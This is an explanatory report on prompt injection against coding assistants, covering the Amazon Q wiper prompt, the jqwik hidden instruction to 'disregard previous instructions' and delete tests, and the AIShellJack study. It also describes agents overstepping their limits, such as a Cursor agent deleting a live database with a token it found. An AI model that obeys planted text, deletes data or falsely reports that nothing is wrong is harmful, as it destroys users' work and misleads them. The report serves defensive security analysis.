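# Prompt injection against coding assistants: deleted data, leaked credentials, silenced security checks, and the permissions that limit them

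## How planted text reaches a coding assistant and becomes an action

A coding assistant is a language model with tools to read and edit files, run commands and call outside services for a developer. Examples include GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. These assistants read a lot of text that the developer did not write, such as other people's code, bug reports, web pages and program output. An attacker who can write in any of those places can plant instructions for the model there. Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection and the planted text the payload. If the attack succeeds, the assistant carries out the payload with the developer's access to files, accounts and servers.

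### The working loop

The software around the model, called the harness, assembles the text the model sees, known as the context, and performs the actions the model requests. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, described the sequence for Codex. The harness builds a prompt from a system message, a list of available tools, standing instructions, a note on the working folder and, last, the developer's request. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request that the harness do something, such as list a folder or run a test. The model cannot access the disk itself, so the harness performs the call, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a message for the developer instead of another tool call. A single request can lead to hundreds of calls.

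Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes an ordinary task in which a developer asks Claude Code to fix failing tests. The assistant runs the test suite, reads the errors, searches for and reads the relevant source files, edits them and runs the tests again. Apart from the developer's one short sentence, most of the text in this process comes from programs and files, and each new piece shapes the model's next step. The assistant can also run any command that the developer could run from the terminal.

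### One stream for instructions and data

Harnesses label what they send. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* shows a Copilot request with the system message, the user's question and the tool output in separate fields, each labelled with its role. But the server then merges these fields into a single text prompt. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, described everything as "glued together into a sequence of tokens", the word fragments in which a model processes text. The model can obey instructions in any part of that sequence, including the tool output.

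According to AI Engineer's *AI security*, the software developer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" in September 2022. He took it from SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. The comparison only partly holds, because SQL has a fixed grammar that lets programmers keep a query apart from the data it handles, and a prompt does not. Willison also distinguishes injection, in which the user is the victim, from jailbreaking, in which the user tricks a model into producing embarrassing or forbidden output.

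The format doesn't enforce an order of trust, so model developers try to train models to follow one. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the intended order as system, developer, user, tool, and says that a model should ignore instructions it finds in tool output. OpenAI trains models on conversations in which a lower-ranking message is written to make the model break a higher-ranking rule, and a short script checks whether the model followed the rule. A version of GPT-5 Mini trained this way resisted injections better than the original on two benchmarks.

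Models vary in how well they learn to prioritize instructions by source. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,688 scenarios. When a user's request conflicted with the system's rules, models followed the rules 84.6% of the time on average. When an instruction in a tool's output conflicted with the user's request, they followed the user 69.6% of the time. Overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%, and a model that reliably kept to the system's rules when users asked it to break them could still follow a conflicting instruction from a tool.

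Even the best of those scores may overstate the protection, because the test cases are fixed and an attacker can keep trying. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, summarised an experiment in which researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences against injection and jailbreaking, adjusting their attempts as they went. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, though the originally reported attack success rates for most of them were near zero.

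*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) offers an explanation based on the model's internal activity. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role labels and trained probes, small classifiers that read this activity, to detect which role the model assigned to the text. When the label and the writing style indicated different roles, the model followed the style, so text that imitated a trusted role was given that role's authority. GitHub's tester had seen the same effect in Copilot, where a payload that copied the system prompt's wording and added a line of its own tended to pass for part of that prompt, even though it was labelled as tool output.

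Until applications began to fetch text on a model's behalf, most people had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) defined indirect prompt injection as placing prompts in data that a model is likely to retrieve while it works, and they demonstrated it against Bing's chat service and code-completion engines. They compared processing untrusted retrieved text to running arbitrary code. One route they identified is a prompt hidden in code that a project imports from a public repository.

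### Entry points and their rank

Planted text can reach today's assistants from many more places. The main ones differ in who can write there and how the text gets to the model.

| Entry point | Who can write there | How the text reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration files such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md | Anyone whose change enters the project | At the start of a session, with the rank of a user's message |
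| Source files, documentation, file names | Authors of the project and of the code it imports | As tool output, when the assistant opens or lists files |
| Tickets and pull requests (proposed code changes) | On a public project, almost anyone | As tool output |
| Test and build output | Whoever wrote the code that runs | As tool output |
| Web pages | The site's owner, and visitors who can post | As tool output, in Claude Code usually through another model's summary |
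| Services connected through the Model Context Protocol | The service's operator, and anyone who can add data to it | As tool descriptions and as tool output |

Most of this material enters at the lowest level of the intended order, but configuration files are the exception. According to *IH-Benchmark and the Instruction Hierarchy Gap* (2026), a blog analysis of Codex, the harness inserts each AGENTS.md file as a user-role message, while file contents and command output get the lowest tier. Claude Code also delivers CLAUDE.md as a user message, directly after the system prompt, and Anthropic calls it "context, not enforced configuration". A sentence in such a file therefore has about the same standing as a request the developer typed, even if a colleague, the author of a downloaded template or a stranger wrote it.

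In an interactive session, Claude Code asks the developer whether to trust a folder the first time it runs there, and asks again before a project's instruction file pulls in text from outside the working directory. But these dialogs only ask about a folder or a list of files, and a developer who wants to start work has little reason to read every line before accepting. The problem is worse when an automated job loads configuration files from a stranger's pull request.

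The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is a common standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. An MCP server can offer read-only resources, reusable prompt templates, and tools that the model can call (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026, *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*). Each tool comes with a description, which Codex places in the prompt ahead of the developer's request, so a malicious operator can hide a payload there that reaches the model before the tool is called. Tool results are a separate risk, because even a legitimate server for reading tickets will deliver a ticket that contains planted instructions. These servers get little oversight. Bolin notes that Codex leaves MCP tools to enforce their own guardrails, and Anthropic reviews connectors before listing them in its directory but does not security-audit any MCP server.

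A web page can carry planted instructions even if it has no connection to the project. In a 2025 demonstration that Willison recorded, the security firm PromptArmor hid instructions in one-pixel type on a page posing as an integration guide. Google's Antigravity coding tool read the page, collected credentials (secrets such as passwords and API keys) from the user's workspace and sent them out through its browser. Claude Code has a second model summarise the page for the model that can use tools. This probably removes some planted instructions, but the second model could carry one over into its summary.

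### From a planted sentence to a command

In a harmless, invented example, a developer downloads a small library for formatting dates and asks an assistant why one of its tests fails. Between the paragraphs on code style and licences, the library's contributor guide contains a one-sentence instruction for AI tools to create an empty text file in the project before doing anything else.

The harness sends the developer's question to the model. The model requests the contributor guide, a sensible first step in an unfamiliar project, and the harness reads it and appends its text to the context. The context now contains both the developer's question and the planted sentence, which looks much like the project rules around it. If the model treats the sentence as one of those rules, its next reply is a tool call to create the file.

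The harness receives a tool name, arguments and an identifier, in the same format as every other call. Nothing in the call records which text prompted it. The command runs under the developer's account unless a permission prompt (a request that the user approve the call) or a sandbox (limits the operating system puts on a process) prevents it. The harness adds the result to the context, and the model turns to the failing test. The developer gets an answer to the question and also one stray file, which they may not notice.

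The chain would be the same if the planted sentence asked for something worse. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* that a payload in neutral wording, such as a supposed debugging step, can pass for a legitimate project requirement.

### Leaks, destruction and false signals

GitHub's tester got Copilot to leak a credential by planting instructions in an issue, GitHub's name for a ticket, and then asking Copilot what the issue was about. Copilot read an access token from a file on the tester's machine and sent it to an outside website as part of a web address, without asking for confirmation. GitHub has since closed that route.

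The case fits a pattern that Willison named the "lethal trifecta". An attacker can make an assistant steal data when the assistant has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. If any one of these is missing, the theft fails. A coding assistant with a terminal and a network connection tends to have all three from the start. Even a single MCP server can provide all three. Willison's example is GitHub's own server, which could read public issues written by strangers, access private repositories, and create pull requests that carried the private data out.

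Deleting data requires less access than stealing it. An attacker can get an assistant to empty a database if it reads untrusted content and has write access, even if it has no access to secrets and no way to send data back to the attacker. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so some damage can be reversed, but Anthropic says that these checkpoints cannot cover actions on remote databases, services or deployments.

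Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) tries to cover such harm with one rule. Without supervision, an agent should have at most two of three properties in a session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate externally. Willison welcomed the addition of "change state", since his own trifecta covers only theft. But in an addendum to *New prompt injection papers*, he objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrustworthy input and the power to change state as safe, although it can do harm even without access to private data. Meta's reasoning is that an agent without access to sensitive systems, for instance in a test environment, can't break anything important. That depends on what counts as sensitive, which surely should include a developer's only copy of a week's work, even if it contains nothing secret.

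The remaining harm is to the information people rely on for security. An assistant that reviews code can pass over a flaw because of an instruction in a comment, or report a check as clean when it was not. This doesn't require write access, only someone who trusts the report. Greshake and colleagues foresaw it in 2023, when they described models as a manipulable layer between people and information. The GitHub payload also included an instruction for the assistant to say, after the theft, that there was nothing to worry about.

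Models may be weakest at keeping planted text from altering their responses or the task they were given. In McCauley and colleagues' tool-output tests, average compliance was lower for requirements that protected the response and the task than for limits on disclosure and tool use. Several models that refused an unauthorised action still let planted text change the facts they reported.

### Injection, mistake and malware

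An assistant can misread a request to tidy up and delete the wrong files without any attack, and the result looks the same as if an attacker had caused it. Meta lists such mistakes as a separate threat that its rule does not address. A filter that looks for planted instructions would also miss them, because there are no planted instructions to find.

Ordinary malware also differs from planted text in that it does its damage whether or not a language model reads it. It follows a fixed script and may fail in an environment its author did not expect. Planted text can state only a goal and leave the assistant to work out the steps. When Liu and colleagues planted an instruction to find cloud credentials, the assistant began by scanning the whole disk, then narrowed the search to the home directory because the full scan was inefficient.

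Real attacks often combine prompt injection with conventional malware. Liu and colleagues cite a scan by the security company Snyk of 3,984 agent skills, which are shared instruction packages for assistants. Of the skills that Snyk confirmed as malicious, 91% used both.

Some cases do not fit neatly into one category. In August 2026, Willison (2026) discussed an attack in which Claude Code started a malicious process and then noticed the compromise. A reader pointed out that the model had never followed instructions planted on the website, and Willison agreed, calling it more of a "confused environment attack".

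Telling such cases apart requires a record of what the model had read before the harmful call. Claude Code keeps one on the developer's machine, a plain-text log of every message, tool use and result. If the log contains no planted instruction, injection is unlikely. If it does contain one, injection is more likely but not certain, because the model may have ignored the instruction and then made an unrelated mistake.

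## The deletion prompt shipped in Amazon Q Developer, July 2025

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. In July 2025, AWS released a version of the assistant's extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code that contained a stranger's code. The code tried to start the assistant with instructions to delete the user's files and cloud resources. The extension had more than 964,000 installations when SC Media published *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025).

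### From a stolen token to a public release

AWS develops the extension in a public GitHub repository, where anyone can propose a change. An AWS service called CodeBuild built proposed changes automatically, which meant running outsiders' code on a machine that held an access token for the repository. In a bulletin on CodeBuild, AWS (2025) explained that an outsider could submit a pull request whose code copied the token from the machine's memory. An attacker had done this to two AWS repositories, including the one for the extension.

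A read-only token would have made the theft less harmful. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) calls the stolen token "inappropriately scoped" because it also let its holder commit code to the repository. The next release automatically included that code.

*Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection*, by the security company Zenity, traces the attack through GitHub's public records. An account named lkmanka58 posted an abusive complaint about Amazon Q on the morning of 13 July. That evening the same account put the prompt into a file that looked like a backup of the extension's code. Twenty minutes later it changed the packaging script to fetch this file and build it into the extension. The script did this only in production builds, so AWS's tests ran on clean code. The commit had the same description as a change by another contributor,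 which probably made it look routine. AWS released version 1.84.0 with the attacker's code on 17 July.

The attacker described the access differently, claiming that AWS had handed over "admin credentials on a silver platter" after a pull request in late June. Zenity searched the archive and found no activity by that account in the repository in June. The attacker may have used another account, and a pull request that triggered an automatic build would also fit AWS's explanation.

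AWS removed the malicious change late on 18 July. The fix had three reviewers, more than Zenity saw on neighbouring changes. Version 1.85.0 followed early on 19 July (UTC), about 31 hours after 1.84.0. The public learned of the incident on 23 July from 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*. GitHub's timestamps are better evidence for when the fix was released than accounts that put it after that story, such as *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code* (Johnivan, 2025), which dates 1.85.0 to 24 July.

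AWS published its bulletin on the evening of 23 July, nearly five days after releasing the fixed version. The Information's *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool* criticised the delay because an earlier notice would have let customers check their computers immediately. In the bulletin, AWS warned that the code was still present wherever version 1.84.0 was installed, and told customers to remove that version.

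### What the prompt asked for, and why it failed

The prompt contained instructions for the assistant to return the computer to nearly its factory state. The assistant was to start with the user's home folder, then look for AWS logins saved on the machine and use them to delete resources in the user's cloud account. AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* lists the targets in that account as storage buckets (Amazon's containers for files), servers and user accounts. The instructions also required the assistant to log what it deleted and continue until it had finished.

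The attacker's code started the command-line version of Amazon Q, a program separate from Visual Studio Code, with every tool approved in advance and all interaction switched off, so the user would not have seen a permission prompt. A reader of Tom's Hardware's *Hacker injects malicious, potentially disk-wiping prompt into Amazon's AI coding assistant* doubted that the attack could have worked because Visual Studio Code asks users to accept an agent's commands, but these commands would have run in the separate program.

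AWS says a syntax error stopped the code from executing and that the code changed no customer's systems. NIST's *CVE-2025-8217 Detail* (2025), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, says the injected code did run when the extension started, but the error kept it from successfully calling the command-line program. So the attacker's code ran on users' computers, but the prompt never reached a model. This may be why some users told reporters that the prompt had "triggered" without doing damage.

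The attacker said the failure was deliberate, describing the prompt as "a wiper designed to be defective" and a test of whether AWS would own up. AWS's explanation, a syntax error, doesn't contradict this, and the public evidence can't show whether the error was deliberate. The attacker's intention makes little difference to how exposed users were, because anyone who could put a broken call to an assistant into the release could have put in a working one, or ordinary malware that needed no assistant.

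### Injected text that came with the product

This was a supply-chain compromise, in which an attacker alters a product before it reaches its users. The prompt was injected text because neither AWS nor the user wrote it, but it did not arrive through tool output, as injected text usually does. The extension would have given it to the assistant as the opening request, where the user's own words normally go, so training a model to ignore instructions in tool output would not have helped. Caution about which projects to open would not have helped either, because starting the editor would have been enough to trigger the prompt.

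Amazon Q was also vulnerable to prompt injection through files it read. In October 2025, AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) acknowledged injection problems that required an open chat session and a command that read a malicious file. The assistant could run some of those commands without asking the user, and in some cases invisible characters could hide the file's contents.

Most of the remedies for the July incident concerned the build system. AWS added protection against reading tokens from memory and advised its customers not to build strangers' pull requests automatically. In August 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found a flaw in four other AWS repositories that were supposed to build changes only from approved GitHub accounts. As Wiz's *CodeBreach* explains, the filter accepted any account number that contained an approved number. GitHub assigns account numbers in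 sequence, and a new number containing a given maintainer's six-digit number came up about every five days. The researchers registered an account with a matching number and submitted a useful-looking fix with a hidden payload. They then took a token from a process that the new memory protection had missed, which gave them administrator rights over the AWS software kit for JavaScript. AWS corrected the filters within 48 hours of Wiz's report and found no sign that anyone else had exploited them.

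### How backups come within an assistant's reach

The Amazon Q prompt did not mention backups, but companies often keep them in the kind of storage bucket it targeted. A backup protects against deletion only if whoever deletes the original can't also delete the backup. In a cloud account, deleting a database and deleting its backups are both requests to the provider, which checks only whether the credential permits them. The job that makes the backups often also has permission to delete old ones, to limit storage costs. If a developer's laptop holds a credential with all these permissions, an assistant running there has them too.

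Versioning is the lightest protection. The storage service keeps earlier versions of each file, and an ordinary delete only hides the file behind a marker, which the owner can remove. But a sufficiently powerful credential also allows the old versions to be deleted one by one.

Time-locked storage closes that gap by blocking deletion of a version before a set date. Amazon offers this as Object Lock, which has a strict mode, in which even the account's owner cannot shorten the period, and a looser mode that users with a special permission can override. But in strict mode, a company can't remove a file it wishes it hadn't stored, such as one with a customer's private details, until the lock expires.

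Another approach is to keep the copies in a separate account with its own logins. The everyday credential can then do no more than add new backups. This works only if nobody saves a login for the backup account on the same laptop.

Suppose an online bookshop copies its database to a storage bucket at 2 a.m. every night and keeps each copy for 30 days. A developer's coding assistant has a credential with full control of the shop's main account. At 3 p.m., the assistant deletes the database because of a planted instruction or a mistake, then tries to delete the backups.

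| Where the shop keeps its copies | After an ordinary delete | If the assistant also deletes every old version |
|---|---|---|
| Plain bucket, main account | All copies lost | All copies lost |
| Versioned bucket, main account | All copies recoverable | All copies lost |
| Versioned bucket with a strict 30-day lock | All copies recoverable | All copies recoverable |
| Separate account, no login on the laptop | Copies untouched | Copies untouched |

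Even in the good outcomes, the shop loses 13 hours of orders because the latest copy dates from 2 a.m. A continuous archive can reduce that loss. The hosting company Railway, for example, offers to save a running log of a database's changes to a separate storage bucket. The owner can then restore the database to any moment the archive covers. The archive needs the same protection as the nightly copies, or the assistant can delete it too.

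### PocketOS: a deletion with no attacker

On Friday 24 April 2026, an assistant deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. Its founder, Crane, published the first account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the next day. Railway, which hosted the database, published its own account after recovering the data. Neither company reported any planted text.

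The coding assistant Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in staging, a test copy of the system, when it encountered a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume, the virtual disk that holds a database, using a token it found in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it was valid for every operation in the account. The volume held the live database. One request deleted it in nine seconds, along with the backups that PocketOS could see.

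Crane restored a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect rental cars, and the firms had no record of these customers. He spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by Abdelwahab, agrees with Crane's about the token and the request. A deletion made through Railway's website could be undone for 48 hours, but one made through its API took effect immediately. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular tasks or environments, while Abdelwahab said that narrower tokens existed but the creation process did not make that option obvious. Both companies had an interest in their own version, but even by Railway's account, a customer could easily create an unrestricted token without meaning to.

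The accounts also differ on the backups. Crane believed they had been on the deleted volume and were gone. Headlines repeated this, and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* added that the hosting company had wiped the backups too. Abdelwahab later explained that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable, but that Railway also keeps disaster copies at another site, whether or not a customer has set up backups. Railway restored all of PocketOS's data because copies existed that the token could not reach. Keeping backups in a separate account works on the same principle.

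Customers could not have counted on that rescue. Eleven days earlier, another customer lost a volume through the same interface and asked for help in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost*, which doesn't mention an AI agent. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. Provider snapshots may also not help when someone deletes data inside a running database but leaves the volume in place. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a reply to a customer in that position called it a very different scenario from PocketOS's.

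Railway now delays all deletions by 48 hours, including deletions of backups. This would have prevented most of the damage to PocketOS, since Crane raised the alarm within ten minutes. The delay is less effective against an attacker, who could plant a second instruction telling the assistant to report that nothing is wrong, so that the deletion might go unnoticed until the 48 hours had passed.

Written rules did not stop the deletion either. Crane's project instructions and, by his account, Cursor's own told the assistant not to take destructive steps without a request. He published the assistant's "confession", which listed the rules it had broken, but an explanation a model generates after the event is weak evidence of what caused the action. His conclusion that limits have to be built into the token and the service that carries out the deletion is better supported. A token with narrower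 permissions would have blocked the request whether it came from a mistake or an injected prompt.

Accidental losses have continued. In September, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'* that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Another agent, with access to a production server, reportedly erased a finished season of a TV show (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*).

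### Has injected text destroyed any backups?

There is no publicly confirmed case of a prompt injection making a coding assistant delete a user's data. The Amazon Q prompt targeted cloud storage but never reached a model. In May 2026, the test library jqwik included an instruction for AI agents to delete code. Google's researchers also searched a large archive of public web pages and found sites with instructions to delete every file on an assistant's machine. In a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, they judged their example unlikely to succeed and attributed most of what they found to individual site owners running experiments or pranks. Controlled tests on Cursor and GitHub Copilot have since measured how often better-made payloads work.

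The lack of a confirmed case is only modestly reassuring. A company that loses its backups may not publish the assistant's logs, so an injection could be mistaken for an accident. In the PocketOS incident, an assistant found a forgotten token and deleted a live database without an attacker's guidance, so an injected prompt would not need to spell out those steps.

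## The jqwik test library that told AI agents to delete code, May 2026

On 25 May 2026, Johannes Link released version 1.10.0 of jqwik, a free library he maintains for testing programs written in Java and related languages. Whenever this version ran a project's tests, it printed an extra line with an instruction for AI agents to disregard their previous instructions and delete all jqwik tests and code. Link added the line on purpose, whereas the deletion prompt in Amazon Q had got into a release ten months earlier through a stolen token.

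The tests belong to jqwik's users. A developer writes a rule, for example that sorting a list twice gives the same result as sorting it once, and jqwik checks it on many generated inputs. An agent that obeyed the line would therefore delete its own user's work.

Link had argued on his blog in November 2025 that generative AI is unethical and that a software project is entitled to oppose it. According to *Protestware for coding agents* (2026), the release notes for 1.10.0 "strongly discouraged" using the library with coding agents. The notes did not mention the printed line.

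Developers had used their own packages for protest before. In 2022, the maintainer of the popular JavaScript packages colors and faker overwrote them with endless loops, and another package, node-ipc, began overwriting files on computers with Russian and Belarusian IP addresses. Other packages that spring only displayed anti-war banners. jqwik also only produced text, but Link wrote it for AI agents to read and hid it from people.

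### How the line reached assistants but not people

After the instruction, jqwik printed two control codes that make a terminal erase the current line and return the cursor to its start, so a person watching the tests run would see a flicker at most. A program that captures the output as raw text doesn't carry out the codes, so it keeps the instruction, followed by a few odd characters.

Coding assistants usually capture output in this second way. Snyk's *Protestware by open source maintainer to hinder agentic coding* (2026) explains that build servers and the test panels in many code editors do too, so people could still find the line in a log. jqwik's user guide later said the erasing was meant "to not disturb the reading experience for human readers".

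Test output is a good place to plant an instruction because an assistant fixing a failing build has to read it after every run, and may see the same instruction many times in one session. Any library the tests load can print to the test output, including one the developer never chose but another library depends on.

A model also can't ignore every instruction in test output, because genuine error messages often contain instructions it needs to follow, such as to install a missing package or correct a setting. It has to identify which ones serve the developer's request. jqwik's line was an easy case because it had nothing to do with any failing test and contained an open instruction to drop earlier instructions, unlike the supposed debugging steps that Liu and colleagues warned about.

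*Protestware for coding agents* adds that a library's author could also plant text in exception messages, warnings about outdated functions and package descriptions.

### What happened to users

Most of what is known about how an assistant responded comes from one Java developer, Ramon Batllet, who opened an issue on jqwik's GitHub page on 27 May and another on Claude Code's 19 minutes later. An automated service had updated Batllet's project to the new version of jqwik. By Batllet's account, Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 4.7, flagged the line the first time it ran the tests and did not obey it. It then traced the text to its source file in jqwik and saved a note so that later sessions on the project would recognise it.

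Batllet included a sample of the output and a digital fingerprint of the library file, so anyone could confirm that version 1.10.0 printed the line. Claude Code's refusal is harder to check because it rests on Batllet's description of one session. There is little reason to doubt that description, but one session can't show how often Claude Code would refuse. Ars Technica reported the refusal on 28 May and Snyk repeated the account on 2 June, but neither is known to have tested it.

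The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, wrote in a brief on a different attack that the jqwik instruction was detected and halted by Claude Code, "although not by other agents". The brief named no other agent and described no test. It cites the Ars Technica report on the incident. According to the summary in *When the Maintainer Is the Attacker*, that report described Claude's refusal and only implied that less hardened agents would have obeyed. Batllet had also warned of what could happen "if a less-robust agent had followed it". AI Now may have presented this possibility as fact, or it may have meant only that nobody had reported another agent stopping the instruction.

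Several accounts describe actual deletions. Gizmodo's *Dev Says He's Getting Threats After Leaving a Booby Trap* wrongly describes jqwik as an app that would delete any project in which it detected an AI agent. The library contained no code to detect agents or delete anything. TechSpot quotes HD Moore, head of the security company runZero, as saying that jqwik "also deleted tests written by the user". But Moore qualified this with "likely" and named no user, so he was probably describing the instruction rather than an actual deletion.

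IT Question Answer's *Java Developer Weaponizes Hidden Bot Instructions to Protect Open-Source Project*, a rewrite of a story in The Register, makes the boldest claim. It describes a wave of developers who found their tests "wiped clean", but it too names none of them. The Register was vaguer. It invited readers to guess what had happened and then mentioned many unhappy users, who could have been angry about the instruction without having lost anything.

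The title of one complaint on jqwik's GitHub page alleged that embedded malware had destroyed months of work. Programmers who discussed it online asked why the work wasn't under version control, and some called the post a fake. No log or list of missing files has come to light to settle whether the loss happened.

One first-hand observation supports Claude Code's refusal, but the claims about other agents and deleted tests have no traceable evidence. Snyk's answer to whether the injection worked was "Mostly no, from what's been reported." A weaker assistant may still have followed the injected instruction without anyone publishing the result. The models McCauley and colleagues tested often followed instructions in tool output, although most of those instructions were presumably less crude than Link's.

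### How much an obedient assistant could have destroyed

Most programmers keep their code under version control, which stores a snapshot of the project each time they commit changes. If an assistant deletes a committed test, the developer can restore it from the last snapshot in seconds. If a developer commits 40 tests on Monday, writes three more on Tuesday without committing them, and an assistant then deletes all 43, the developer permanently loses only the three new tests and any edits made to the others since Monday's commit.

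Version control snapshots usually sit in a hidden folder inside the project, so an assistant that took "delete" to mean the whole project could remove them too. A copy on a separate server, out of the assistant's reach, would survive. Version control also doesn't protect databases or other material that developers keep outside it.

A developer may also not notice the loss, because the next test run will leave out any failures the deleted tests would have reported. Snyk advises anyone who used an agent with version 1.10.0 to search the project's history for unexplained deletions of tests and source files.

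Preventing an assistant from deleting files outside its workspace would not protect a project's tests, because they are inside the workspace, where the assistant needs write access to do its job. *When the Maintainer Is the Attacker* argues, however, that an agent with this limit could not carry out the jqwik instruction. Snyk recommends restricting writes while tests run. That stops the test process from deleting files, but an assistant following the instruction would delete them afterwards, in a separate tool call, unless the restriction was still in force.

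### Why dependency scanners let it through

Companies scan the outside libraries their software depends on for known vulnerabilities and signs of malware, such as code that runs during installation, contacts unknown servers, writes to unexpected files or disguises its own text. jqwik 1.10.0 printed a short sentence in plain English and did none of these things. Printing is normal for a test library, and *Protestware for coding agents* notes that the new version made the same requests to the operating system as the previous one.

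Checks on a package's origin don't help either. They can show that a file matches the official release, or that the project's usual build process produced it from the published source. Both were true of jqwik. Nobody had stolen Link's account or tampered with his release, so even a perfect check would have found the package genuine.

Vulnerability databases are also poorly suited to this kind of case. The Amazon Q release got an entry in the US government's database, but *When the Maintainer Is the Attacker* found none for jqwik. Snyk points out that the entries are meant for accidental defects, whereas Link added the line deliberately and the library worked as he intended. The weakness was in any assistant that would obey the line.

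Now that people know the exact sentence, a scanner could search for it, but a maintainer could reword it in a minute. A scanner could also flag output containing codes that erase a line, but it would miss other ways of hiding text, such as invisible characters, and would flag some harmless programs that use the same codes to draw progress bars. Anyone who read the changes to jqwik's source would have understood the hidden instruction at once, because Link had given the function a name that showed it was for coding agents, but few teams read the source of a routine update to a test library.

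### The right to refuse and the hidden instruction

Link called the line "openly communicated resistance". His objections to generative AI include its energy use, electronic waste, misinformation and the handling of other people's intellectual property. He had published the source code and stated his opposition, and he gave the library away for free. OSnews, a technology news site, defended him, arguing that people who let an AI tool add code they don't understand are responsible for the consequences. One OSnews reader added that the instruction put at risk only work that used jqwik against its author's wishes.

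Batllet accepted that a developer may want to keep AI agents away from a project, but objected to a hidden destructive instruction given without warning, because it would harm the person using the agent. Batllet didn't ask Link to remove the message, but proposed documenting it, adding a switch to turn it off, or replacing the deletion with something harmless that would still test whether an agent obeyed.

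Both sides also argued about the licence. Readers at OSnews pointed out that the Eclipse Public License, which jqwik uses, does not forbid use with AI. Others replied that language models break such licences by reproducing code without the required notices. That complaint concerns the companies that train models and the people who publish the output. It doesn't show that a developer breaks the licence by having an assistant run jqwik's tests.

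Link's claim that he had a right to refuse is stronger than his claim that he acted openly. He owed nobody support for AI tools, and he could have stopped developing jqwik, changed the licence of future versions or printed a visible notice. The source was public, but the people most exposed received the update automatically or through another library, and the control codes hid the warning from them if they watched the tests in a terminal. Telling AI agents to stop would have expressed the same refusal without putting anyone's files at risk.

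The thread was closed about five hours after it opened, after a paragraph about the printed line was added to the user guide. Batllet dropped jqwik, saying that a library whose maintainer would knowingly ship a destructive payload did not meet the project's trust requirements. A maintainer of PostgreSQL's Java driver said he would also look for another library. Link told Ars Technica that he was "getting threats from many sides" and would not comment further until he had consulted a lawyer.

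### What version 1.10.1 changed

Link soon released version 1.10.1 with a milder message. It says AI agents must not use the library, and tells them to disregard previous instructions and ignore all jqwik test results. Gizmodo reported that by 29 May, the release notes also advised people to stop using 1.10.0.

The new message is visible in a terminal by default. A user can turn the erasing back on with a setting, but jqwik still prints the message, so an assistant reading raw output receives it either way. Teams that want to keep the message from reaching their assistants can stay on a version older than 1.10.0 or switch to another library.

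The new instruction no longer involves deleting anything, and Snyk calls it non-destructive. It could still do harm if an assistant obeyed only the second half, ignoring jqwik's results but continuing to work. The assistant might then overlook a failing test and tell the developer that the code was ready. The developer has a better chance of catching this than with 1.10.0 because the message now appears on the screen.

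## 314 planted instructions tested on Cursor and GitHub Copilot

Batllet's single session with jqwik doesn't show how often assistants obey planted text. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured this for Cursor and GitHub Copilot in *Your AI, My Shell*, using a test system called AIShellJack. They planted 314 attack instructions in files of coding rules. On one project, the assistants carried out between 41.1% and 83.4% of them, depending on the tool and the model. They published the results in September 2025 and revised the paper in April 2026, but the software they tested dates from mid-2025.

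### From an attack catalogue to a rule file

The payloads come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that attackers have used in real intrusions, grouped by aim, such as stealing credentials or avoiding detection. The security company Red Canary maintains an open-source library of small tests for these techniques, which companies run on their own machines to check whether their security software detects them. Liu and colleagues used Linux tests covering 70 techniques.

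Each test has a description of a task and a command that carries it out. The researchers generally planted only the description and kept the command as an answer key, so the assistant had to work out the command itself. If a description openly mentioned an adversary or theft, they rewrote it in neutral technical language. They then put every description into the same short template, which presented the task as a routine part of the work and told the assistant to do it first.

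The team put the template into coding-rule files, configuration files that tell an assistant how to write code for a project. Developers often download these files from public collections. The team took five files from a collection with more than 33,000 GitHub stars and paired each with a popular open-source project. The projects included a C++ program and a Chrome extension, and ranged from 1,400 to 10,000 lines of code.

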